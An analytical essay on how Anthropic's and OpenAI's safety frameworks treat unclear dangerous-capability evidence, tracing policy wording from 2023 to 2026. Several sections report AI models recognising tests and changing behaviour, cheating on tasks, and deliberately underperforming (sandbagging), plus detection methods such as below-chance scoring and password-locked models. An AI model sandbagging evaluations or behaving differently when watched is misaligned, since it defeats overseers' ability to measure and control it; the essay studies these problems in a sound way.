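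The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence against a threefold or larger effect for similar people using similar models. It cannot rule out a doubling or establish that there was any benefit. Whether this keeps a model below Anthropic's weapons threshold depends on what it means to "significantly" help a novice, which the policy did not quantify. The result comes close to ruling the capability out if "significantly" means tripling the success rate, but it doesn't help if the word means multiplying the rate by 1.5.

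The trial also does not meet the elicitation requirement. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. Nobody had fine-tuned the models or connected them to specialised tools. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. They also left out the work of acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. The developers have since replaced every model used in the trial.

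The researchers chose the models because they had scored well on written biology tests, but the models gave novices little practical help. Proxy tests can evidently raise false alarms as well as miss dangers. Hong and colleagues also suggest that experts may benefit more than beginners, because experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question. If so, the assumption behind the "easiest" risk models is doubtful, since a model that fails to help a beginner might still help a trained biologist.

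### Weak elicitation and exhausted tests

Goemans and colleagues say that evaluators trying to elicit a capability should keep improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further effort brings little gain. Developers under release deadlines will be tempted to stop sooner, for example by reusing the methods that worked on their last model.

A result from a neighbouring field suggests that this shortcut is unsafe. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell a test from real use by asking them questions about transcripts. Questions that worked well on one model sometimes performed close to chance on another, and choosing the best questions for each model usually revealed more ability than using a fixed set. The safety frameworks cover different skills, but testing for them involves the same problem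 of finding the right prompt.

A test can also become too easy. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues proposed Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag challenges, as one source for their proxy tasks. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was solving all of the challenges, according to *Overview*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for the model. When this happens, the developer has to fall back on expert judgement or build a harder test, which usually costs more and produces scores the developer has less experience interpreting. Until the replacement is ready, a strict default should apply more often, but in practice this is also when the pressure to loosen the standard of evidence is greatest.

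### Models that recognise tests

In the same study, Li and colleagues showed twelve models a set of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. They measured the probability that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and among the commercial developers, the newest model in each family scored highest. OpenAI has found the same trend in its own models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

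A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence that it can is now fairly strong. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour and adding such reasoning reduced it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, openly tentative experiment that added one line telling Claude Fable 5.2 it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model's rate of cheating on a task fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57 to 53 per cent.

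Developers do not yet routinely report the size of this effect. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company did not publish how far, or in which direction, the model's behaviour changed.

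Models can behave less safely in tests than in real use, the opposite of the usual concern. Infobae describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, on which OpenAI relied, in which all six models tested respected warnings less often in a safety test than in comparable real use, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. The results depended on how the models interpreted the test. Those that correctly identified it as a test about warnings succeeded 61 per cent of the time, while those that took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions succeeded 23 per cent. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of safety in robot control, awareness of the test had no systematic effect on outcomes.

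Almost all of this evidence is about whether a model behaves well, whereas an inability argument is about what it can do. A model that knows it is taking a biology test and does its best still gives a valid result. Awareness can even inflate a skill score and cause a false alarm, as when a model recognises a benchmark and looks up the answer key. When ruling out a capability, the narrower danger is that a model recognises the test and deliberately performs worse.

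### Models that underperform on purpose

*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) recounts that van der Weij and colleagues prompted leading models to fail dangerous-capability tests selectively while keeping their general performance, and that Meinke and colleagues observed some models underperforming strategically without being told to. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered deliberate deception by the models of the time very unlikely, and thought it mattered less for arguments about human misuse. That second judgement is open to question, because a model that hides its knowledge of pathogens from testers could still reveal it to a user who finds the right prompt.

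Deliberate underperformance can sometimes be caught with a method psychologists use to test for faked memory loss. Someone who knows nothing scores at chance on a multiple-choice test, so a score well below chance requires knowledge of the right answers. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies this method to AI. With 100 questions of four options each, a guesser gets about 25 right, and fewer than one guesser in a thousand would get 10 or fewer. But the small models in that experiment did not score below chance when told to do badly. One of them, Llama-3-8B, favoured certain answer positions instead. According to the follow-up study, a more sophisticated model could imitate the whole response pattern of a model that doesn't know the answers.

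The alternative is to make the model reveal the ability. Researchers test ways to do this on "password-locked" models, which they train to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. They then try to recover the skill by fine-tuning or other means. Goemans and colleagues regard fine-tuning on correct examples as good protection, since a model could probably not resist it without a sudden jump in ability that developers would notice. It works less well if the examples are poor. Reading a model's internal activity for signs of deception is less dependable so far. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), such detectors vary from model to model and generalise poorly across kinds of deception.

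Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on potential sandbagging in dangerous-capability tests. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that their covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

Even a modest chance of deliberate failure can change the decision. In the invented example, suppose that one in five of the dangerous models the stronger test would have caught recognises the test and deliberately fails it. The test then catches 76 per cent of dangerous models instead of 95, and a model with a clean result still has about a 2.9 per cent chance of being dangerous. That is above the break-even line, and higher than the chance after a clean result on the weaker test when no model fails deliberately.

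### Whether absence can ever be proved

Critics of a strict default can object that a developer can never rule a capability out, because there is always another prompt to try or another threat to imagine. The higher tier would then apply to every model.

Taken literally, the objection is wrong about the clauses. Anthropic had to show only that reaching a threshold was unlikely, and the cost-of-error rule lets testing stop well short of certainty. Many models easily meet that standard. METR's template lets a developer of weaker models rely on cheap benchmarks as long as the scores are far below those of human experts, because no realistic amount of prompting would close the gap.

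The objection has more force for models near the frontier. Better elicitation and more attempts reduce the uncertainty about a known threat, but neither helps with a threat nobody has listed. Goemans and colleagues call this problem of completeness perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases. A developer facing this problem could apply the higher tier to each new model by default, or stop asking a yes-or-no question. Anthropic moved toward the second option in version 3.0 of its policy, which puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk, according to *Section 2* of the unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview card.

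Applying the higher tier by default is harder to defend because safeguards can also hinder legitimate users. Anthropic released its June 2026 model in two forms. The public one, Claude Fable 5, blocks high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and the version without those blocks went only to a small number of trusted partners. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that classifiers flag requests on these and a few other subjects, and that Fable 5 can either refuse them or pass them to a less capable model. Anthropic acknowledged that the precautions were imperfect and could inappropriately hinder performance.

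The company expected the rerouting to affect fewer than 5 per cent of interactions, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a summary by the software vendor Bike4Mind. That average does not show which users are affected most. A virologist or a security engineer may trigger the filter daily, while someone drafting letters may never do so. The figure also does not separate harmless requests from dangerous ones.

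Developers can partly control the burden of false alarms, since a more precise filter or a quick way to verify professional users makes an unneeded safeguard less disruptive. In the invented example, cutting that burden from 2 units to 0.5 lowers the break-even probability to about 0.5 per cent. Even a clean result on the stronger test, which leaves a 0.6 per cent probability that the model has the capability, would then no longer justify moving the model to the lower tier.

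## Anthropic's wording from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's policy contained an explicit default to the higher tier from October 2024 to February 2026. Before that, a model moved up when it passed a test for a dangerous ability. Since February 2026, Anthropic has made no general promise to treat a model as past a threshold when the evidence is unclear. It promises to publish its reasoning about the risk, and its promises to delay a model depend on what competitors do.

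### Version 1.0: a passed test raised the tier

Anthropic set the tests for its first policy in advance, and its board of directors approved them. Passing a test meant that the model had a dangerous ability, such as autonomous replication, in which a model keeps itself running and copies itself without human help. A model that reached the autonomous replication threshold moved to the higher tier automatically, as Anthropic later explained in the changelog for version 2.0.

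Anthropic dealt with uncertainty partly through the design of its tests. If the sixfold margin was right, a model that failed a test would still be below the threshold after a sixfold increase in effective compute, and a borderline model would pass the early test and move to the higher tier. A well-placed margin can therefore have much the same effect as a default-to-higher-tier clause. It doesn't protect against a bad test, though, because setting the margin requires knowing how far a given score is from the real danger.

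According to Anthropic's review of the policy's first year, its tests had not established the margin in one domain, so it relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions" there. It also replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without amending the policy's text, although on one reading the policy required an amendment. Anthropic did not move any model to a higher level because of either lapse, and all its models were still at Level 2 in March 2025. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible for the models of 2024, and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility.

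### Versions 2.0 to 2.2: "act as though"

In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the prespecified tests from its policy. It argued that they could miss new dangers or be stricter than the real threshold, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. It also made autonomous replication a checkpoint, so reaching it prompted more testing and faster preparation but no longer raised the tier.

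In return, Anthropic took on the burden of proof. It borrowed the idea of an affirmative case from safety cases, and credited risk management in "other high-consequence industries" in its announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*.

Under the default clause, if Anthropic determined that it could not make the required showing, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It then had to upgrade the model to Level 3 and confirm in a follow-up assessment that the model did not need Level 4.

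The required upgrade depended on the threshold. For weapons, Anthropic had to meet the Level 3 standards for both deployment and security. For automated research, it needed only the security standard, plus a written case explaining how it had reduced the risks from models that pursue their own goals.

Anthropic also had to prove that its safeguards worked. For deployment, it had to meet seven criteria, including tests by people trying to break through the protections, quick repair of any breach, and continued monitoring. For security, it had to meet four more. If Anthropic could not show that it met these criteria, it would restrict deployment and further training. A lack of proof therefore counted against release in assessing both the model's abilities and the protections around them.

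The words "as though" let Anthropic apply the safeguards without declaring the model dangerous, so caution does less harm to the company's reputation. In the footnote about a "substantial period" of unresolved risk, Anthropic wrote that it would "thus choose to implement the Required Safeguards". The footnote describes this as a choice, although the main text requires it, and sets no limit on how long the period can last.

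### Who sets the clause in motion

The policy's executive summary applies the default if "we are unable" to make the showing, while the section on capability decisions applies it if "we determine we are unable". Weak evidence is enough to trigger the clause under the summary's wording, but under the section's wording the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must first accept that the evidence is weak. Anthropic said that it would follow the judgement of one of these two people where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous.

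An outside biologist might read a published summary of the tests and conclude that they were too easy to count as strong evidence. Under the wording in the policy's summary, she could say that Anthropic had broken its policy by keeping the model at Level 2, but under the wording in the body, she could say only that Anthropic had judged badly.

Anthropic defined a Capability Report, the document that went to the two officers, as one "attesting that a model is sufficiently far" from each threshold. Staff therefore drafted the case for the lower tier, and the default to the higher tier applied only if the officers rejected that case. Anthropic asked internal teams to comment on each report and planned to seek outside views, but it did not require anyone to write the case for the higher tier.

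The default also covered only the dangers for which Anthropic had set a threshold, which were weapons and automated research. Anthropic said it had not set one for cyberattacks because the right level was unclear and the same skills might help defenders. It promised continuing assessment instead, with tests that could come before or after release. An unclear result on a cyberattack test therefore could not move a model to a higher tier. Anthropic's version 3.4 has no threshold for cyberattacks either.

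### When the safeguards were not ready

When the default calls for safeguards that do not yet exist, the policy needs a rule for the meantime. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to "act promptly" to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level, and set out three measures.

- The two officers could approve interim measures that gave "the same level of assurance" as the Level 3 standard but were faster or simpler to put in place. Anthropic's examples were blocking some of the model's answers, passing requests in a risky subject to a weaker model, making automated monitoring more sensitive, and keeping the weights on an isolated network.
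- If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer one below the threshold until the safeguards were ready. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights.
- Anthropic would hold back training of equally capable models until it met the Level 3 security standard. The deployment standard could wait.

A measure with the same level of assurance is probably not the standard because it would inconvenience users more. For example, a company without a precise filter for dangerous biology could refuse every question about viruses, which might be as safe but would be far more annoying. Anthropic promised to choose, among the measures that met the safety criteria, the one that changed the customer's experience least.

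The policy gave the officers considerable discretion over interim measures. They did not have to assess these measures against the seven deployment criteria, and Anthropic set no test for "the same level of assurance". They had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust but did not need approval from either. The policy called for acting "promptly" but set no deadline. Anthropic could therefore release a model before the full Level 3 safeguards existed, as long as the officers judged the substitute equivalent.

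Deleting the weights was the harshest consequence in the document, but Anthropic called it "unlikely" and wrote that stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary" because interim measures were available. A company that has spent heavily on training a model has a strong incentive to judge an isolated network adequate rather than delete the weights.

Anthropic could also change what the higher tier required without changing the default clause. In version 2.2, it stopped requiring the Level 3 security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have standing access to the systems that handle the weights or can request it. Previously the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger comes from many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak that works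 on every request than through theft. This is a fair argument about weapons, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first applied Level 3 to a model, so the standard was already slightly weaker when a model reached it.

### The step to Level 4

At Level 3 the default was demanding but manageable. One level higher, its effect could have been much more severe because of the follow-up assessment. Anthropic allowed itself to deploy *or store* a model only if the model was far enough below all the existing thresholds, or if it had the Level 3 safeguards and Anthropic had confirmed that it was far enough from the next set of thresholds.

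The policy made no provision for a model that had Level 3 safeguards but that Anthropic could not show was below the next thresholds. Anthropic had not yet defined Level 4, and it wrote the interim measures only for models that needed Level 3. Read strictly, the policy did not permit Anthropic even to keep such a model. Anthropic would presumably have defined Level 4 or amended the text before deleting a leading model, but it would have been writing the rule after it had built the model.

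Anthropic had earlier promised to define the tests for the next level by the time it had models at the current one. In version 2.1 it dropped that promise, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels" and the commitment would add complexity. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The change made it more likely that a model would reach the next threshold before Anthropic had worked out what to do, though it may also have made the policy tidier.

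### February 2026

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it replaced the policy, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 "does not cross" the automated-research threshold. It wrote in the same statement that the policy required a case on misalignment "once models cross" the threshold. Under the broader text of version 2.2, Anthropic had to make that case if it could not show that the model was below the threshold. Outsiders needed to know whether Anthropic had shown this, which is slightly different from whether the model crossed the threshold.

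Applying the default would have required little more work at this point. Anthropic had introduced the Level 3 safeguards in May 2025, so only the written case on misalignment remained. It had also already committed to writing sabotage risk reports, which cover the danger that a model might secretly work against its developers, for all future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published the Opus 4.6 report the same day. Anthropic therefore did much of what the default required but declined to say that the default applied.

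Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February and removed the threshold, which in version 2.2 applied to a model that could replace one entry-level researcher. The threshold in the current version is far higher. It applies if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic says it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure, but version 3.4 has none for automated research.

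### What took the default's place

Version 3.4 contains no instruction to treat a model whose status is unresolved as past a threshold. For automated research, Anthropic considers the threshold met "if we determine" that one of its conditions holds. The burden has shifted to showing that a model is past the threshold, and the threshold has no effect without that determination.

| Element | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
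|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Full assessment of a notably more capable model | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis of a significantly more capable release |
| Standard of evidence | Strong evidence that the model lacks the skills | Anthropic's determination that a threshold has been reached |
| Decision-maker | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and the Trust if a comparison with competitors plays a major role |
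| Consequence of unclear evidence | Level 3 safeguards and a check against the next thresholds | Discussion in the Risk Report |
| Return to the lower tier | No separate procedure | Anthropic may change its safeguards if it reports the change |

One part of the table of thresholds in version 3.4 comes close to the old default, because it recommends more safeguards when the evidence is unclear. It covers AI systems that a company relies on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could "plausibly" carry out sabotage making a later catastrophe much more likely. Plausibility is a low bar, and Anthropic writes that the case for safety can rest mainly on the model's limited abilities as long as the risk is "merely plausible". When the risk becomes harder to exclude, the developer should add monitoring, internal restrictions and evidence about how the model tends to behave.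 However, this is a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic itself plans to describe the situation in its Risk Reports, and it expects to meet the recommendation but does not guarantee that it will.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it will do alone and, in a separate column, what all developers should do. The two lists are similar for a model that helps novices make known chemical or biological weapons, since Anthropic promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as its Level 3 protections whatever competitors do. They differ for novel weapons, where Anthropic suggests that the industry would likely need security roughly at level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, but itself promises Level 3 protections over a wider range of uses. Radiological and nuclear weapons, which version 2.2 covered, no longer have a threshold.

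Anthropic's promise about known weapons probably matters more in practice than the loss of the clause, because a company that keeps the safeguards on its leading models does not have to prove anything about each one. The loss is more likely to matter for a small, cheap model released without the filters. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that such a model was below the threshold, unless the model was exempt from full assessment. Now Anthropic has to cover the model in a Risk Report and may simply conclude that the model lacks the ability.

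In its Risk Reports, Anthropic gives graded judgements instead of a yes or no. It argues in the August 2026 report that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models, and that if it existed, catastrophic harm from it would be only "somewhat likely" to be prevented. These judgements are more informative than a tier, but Anthropic has attached no action to any of these terms, so a reader can't know what it would have done had it judged such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

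Anthropic must also explain in each report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must either keep its safeguards in line with the report or track noteworthy changes and disclose them, generally in the next report. It could therefore weaken a safeguard months before disclosing the change, although it promises to make a strong attempt to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk.

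Alongside the reports, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes the progress of one goal, set in February 2026, to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or exceed the findings of all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. It built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. This is real progress on a measurable goal, though Anthropic judged the comparison itself.

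### The conditions about competitors

Before 2026, Anthropic's strict rule already had an exception, and Anthropic would decide whether it applied. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the United States government to regulate.

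Version 3 reverses this order. Anthropic justified the change in the introduction to version 3.1 by arguing that total risk depends on all developers, so if one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

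Its commitments to delay now depend on evidence about competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the new automated-research threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
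- If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall precautions, and delay until it does.

Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost, but it will not necessarily delay anything.

Under version 2.2, unclear evidence about a model led to more safeguards, whereas under version 3, unclear evidence about competitors releases Anthropic from a duty to wait. Developers keep much of their work secret, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is close, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. Under the lead condition, Anthropic needs clear evidence to start a delay but only a change of belief to end one. The condition about strong safety measures is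 not met if a single competitor is careless.

In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even outside these cases. The added sentence creates no obligation, and Anthropic acknowledged on its policy page that it had always been free to pause.

If Anthropic decides that industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively small, it must also compare its safeguards with those of competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Under version 2.2, the Trust had only a consulting role in policy changes, so this increases oversight.

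### Thresholds that moved after the rewrite

Without a default, the definition of a threshold matters more, because a model that does not meet it triggers nothing. Anthropic revised two definitions between April and July 2026.

In version 3.0, Anthropic described dramatic acceleration as compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of AI capabilities progress or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the rate of progress, which is harder to double because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. In version 3.4, Anthropic made the threshold stricter still by requiring progress to be double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate seen before such help.

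Suppose AI systems used to improve ninefold a year in effective compute, a chip shortage would now cut this to threefold, and AI research tools bring it back to ninefold. Since 3 × 3 = 9, a year now brings as much progress as two years would have without the tools, so the rate has doubled as version 3.1 defines it. Under version 3.4, progress would have to reach 81-fold a year, or two years of progress at the old rate. Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a constant rate is a strong reason to expect the same rate to continue. But the tools in this example already contribute a large share of the progress, which could jump as soon as the chip shortage ended.

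Anthropic changed the threshold for novel weapons in version 3.3. Previously, it covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors make chemical or biological weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Now a model must be able to substitute for one of a small number (perhaps hundreds) of world-leading specialists, but the harm need only be comparable to COVID-19. The new wording requires less harm but more ability, so a model that greatly speeds up a capable team without replacing the specialist could have met the old threshold but would not meet the new one.

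Soon after these revisions, Anthropic declared the automated-research threshold met. Its November 2026 filing, which Zinner quotes, based this on what it expected from future models. The wording permits this, since a doubling counts if Anthropic observes "or expect[s]" it, and automation need only be a plausible cause. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, also says Anthropic announced in November that it had activated part of the policy.

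Meeting the threshold triggers Anthropic's plans for logging all critical development work and for stronger security research, and it requires outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports. It does not by itself stop training or release, but either of the delay commitments may then apply.

### The debate about the rewrite

In an assessment published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Williams and Freund cautiously conclude that it is better to be open about constraints "than to keep commitments that won't be followed in practice". They value the Roadmap and the Risk Reports for their transparency, but note that both still rely largely on self-reporting. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. In their view, whether the update does good overall depends on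 how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

The argument from honesty is strong against the Level 4 provisions, which Anthropic would probably have rewritten before obeying. It is weaker against the default itself, because Anthropic acted on the clause for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and so could keep the commitment at least at Level 3. A promise that a company might break also has some use, because the breach is visible and the company has to explain it. The new commitments are much harder to break, and an outsider would have more trouble showing that Anthropic had broken them.

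The argument from competition explains why a company would not promise to pause alone, but not why it should stop treating unclear evidence as a reason for filters and better security, which slow it down far less than a pause. Anthropic can answer that it has kept those safeguards for known weapons regardless of competitors, and that a fixed list of controls for future models is "overly rigid". But version 2.0 had already replaced most such lists with general standards, and a default can require a general standard as easily as a list. Anthropic could have kept the "act as though" sentence and attached it to the strong safety argument that it now recommends to the whole industry.

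According to Techkoll, the campaigning organisation Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic in November 2026 for racing toward AI that can build itself. They object to the race itself, so no wording of a default would satisfy them. Amodei (2026) in effect replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many actors can build powerful AI, so the size of the risk depends on how they build it, including whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

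The words in brackets point to the solution Anthropic now prefers. In version 3.4 it writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough, and Amodei's essay proposes principles for legislation. A regulator with that power could restore the default for all developers at once, which would address the worry about competitors. Until such a regulator exists, the 2026 policy gives outsiders less evidence than the 2025 policy did of whether Anthropic is willing to hold a model back.

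## OpenAI's wording from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has never published a default like the one Anthropic had from 2024 to 2026. In every version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold, and the model keeps the ordinary safeguards unless OpenAI decides that it has. The documents contain cautious provisions, but most of them don't move a model to a higher tier. OpenAI has also been more cautious in practice than its rules required, and in May 2026 it described that practice, in the past tense, in a separate framework.

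### The beta version: four levels, scored twice

In the beta version of December 2023, OpenAI (2023) rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. For weapons, "medium" meant that the model gave experts meaningfully better help in making a known threat. "High" meant that it gave such help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, or enabled an expert to develop a new threat.

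OpenAI planned to score each model twice with the same tests. The pre-mitigation score measured the model without safeguards, including copies fine-tuned for the misuse in question, and determined how well OpenAI had to protect the model from theft. The post-mitigation score measured the model with its safeguards and determined whether OpenAI could release it: "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". OpenAI could continue developing a model only if its post-mitigation score was "high" or below.

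The release rule had a weakness because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on a test made up of them. Its score can drop from high to medium while the knowledge stays in its weights, where a jailbreak might reach it. OpenAI meant to test for the "worst known case" with safeguards in place too, but in 2025 it called using capability tests this way a "flawed approach" and moved away from it.

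The security, deployment and development rules all applied if OpenAI had reached a level or was "forecasted to reach" it. A forecast required OpenAI to prepare safeguards, but the bar on deployment applied only once the model reached the level, because OpenAI set the deadline for safeguards at "the time we hit 'high' pre-mitigation risk". Read alone, the forecast wording would have stopped a release earlier.

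OpenAI also wrote that its approach would "err on the side of safety". It used the phrase to explain why a rise in one of the four areas of risk was enough to trigger the commitments. The phrase doesn't cover unclear test results, so it isn't a default to the higher level, though it is easy to mistake for one. OpenAI admitted that its definitions of the levels were "speculative", yet it gave no instruction for a model that might be either medium or high risk.

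The beta version came closest to reversing the burden of proof at the top risk level, critical. To protect against critical risk, OpenAI needed "dependable evidence that the model is sufficiently aligned" not to begin critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to. The company would continue work that increased capabilities only if it could "reasonably assure" itself that the work was safe. Missing evidence would therefore have stopped the work, but only after OpenAI had found or forecast critical risk.

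### Version 2: what the Safety Advisory Group "may conclude"

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the two scores with two reports. The Capabilities Report covers what the model can do when it rarely refuses and has the best available tools, and the Safeguards Report covers the protections around it.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, which it calls Scalable Evaluations, on every model the framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance at which the model "may have reached a capability threshold". The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, testing by outside evaluators, or attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model.

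If the model stays below the indicative thresholds, the group "may conclude" that the model has reached neither High nor Critical. This wording lets the group ask for more research, but a low score is enough to keep the model in the lower tier. For the equivalent decision, Anthropic also required a map of the threats and a forecast of how elicitation would improve.

A high score also does not prove that a model has passed the threshold. The group makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were, so it can find that a model did well on a poor test and is not past the threshold. OpenAI therefore has a rule for when its staff must investigate further, but no rule for what to do if they still cannot tell.

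How often models get that closer examination depends on where OpenAI sets the indicative thresholds. The company wants tests with "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of flagged models that are past the capability threshold, and recall is the share of models past the capability threshold that the test flags. Raising one usually lowers the other.

Suppose ten models take a test. The four that are past the capability threshold score 50, 62, 71 and 80, and the other six score 20, 28, 35, 41, 55 and 66. An indicative threshold of 70 flags two models, both correctly, so precision is 100 per cent but recall is only 50 per cent. An indicative threshold of 50 flags six models, including all four past the capability threshold, so recall is 100 per cent and precision is about 67 per cent.

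A low indicative threshold could partly substitute for a default to the higher tier, because doubtful models would reach the Safety Advisory Group as possible crossings. But OpenAI doesn't commit to favouring recall over precision when it has to choose.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the group this much judgement. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models that had scored well on written biology tests gave novices little practical help, so a rule that raised the tier based on proxy scores alone would sometimes be wrong. But the group can also use its judgement to dismiss an inconvenient score, and OpenAI sets no standard of evidence for doing so.

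Once the group finds that a model is at High, it can recommend release only if it is "confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize" the risk. Otherwise, it can ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a different kind of release. OpenAI thus requires a positive case that the safeguards are sufficient but not that the capability is absent, so a model that the group never places at High never has to meet the stricter requirement.

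### Where version 2 leans toward caution

OpenAI's view that any one round of elicitation gives only a lower bound weakens its rule about low scores. A lower bound above the threshold shows that the model has the capability, but if the bound is below the threshold, the true ability could be on either side. OpenAI could address this by setting its indicative thresholds well below the level of real danger. It writes that it will "incorporate this uncertainty into our assessments", but does not explain how or by how much.

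Under another provision, OpenAI will start work on the safeguards before making a formal determination if a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold". In its August 2026 post on Astra, OpenAI recalled doing something similar in June 2025, when its models were approaching High in biology and it described the extra testing, outside expertise and security controls it was adding. Early work makes a later High finding less burdensome because the safeguards will be further along, so it probably weakens the temptation to avoid one. But the provision only requires OpenAI to start the work, so without a formal finding it can release the model before the safeguards are finished.

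The closest thing to a default in version 2 deals with sandbagging. If a model underperforms in tests, OpenAI may either find a way to elicit its full ability or use "a conservative upper bound" on how it would have scored if it had tried. For example, a model scores 40 on a test with an indicative threshold of 60, and researchers find signs that it held back. They estimate that it would otherwise have scored between 45 and 70. Under the conservative rule they use 70, so the model counts as having crossed the indicative threshold even though its measured score was below it.

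This is the reasoning behind a default-to-higher-tier clause, since doubt about the result counts against the model. But OpenAI lists it under "Potential response", for a research area where it has not yet set thresholds. The response also covers only one source of doubt. A model that scored 40 because its testers wrote poor prompts gets no upper bound, although its true ability could be just as uncertain.

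One of OpenAI's safeguards requires it to show that a model lacks a capability. Before OpenAI uses a model at High in cybersecurity on a large scale internally, it needs protection against the model's own misalignment. It can meet this requirement by showing that the model "is not capable of carrying out tasks autonomously", and the suggested evidence is tests in which the model fails to do so. If the test results are unclear, the claim fails and OpenAI needs another protection, such as close monitoring or tight limits on what the model can access. OpenAI could have applied the same reasoning when deciding whether a model is at High, but did not.

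### The Critical level

For each of its three areas of risk, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This wording is stricter than much of the rest of the framework, because OpenAI cannot continue on the grounds that no standard exists yet. However, the halt ends when OpenAI writes the standard, and OpenAI itself judges whether the standard is good enough. On paper, it must also put the safeguards in place, because a separate rule requires sufficient safeguards during the development of a Critical model.

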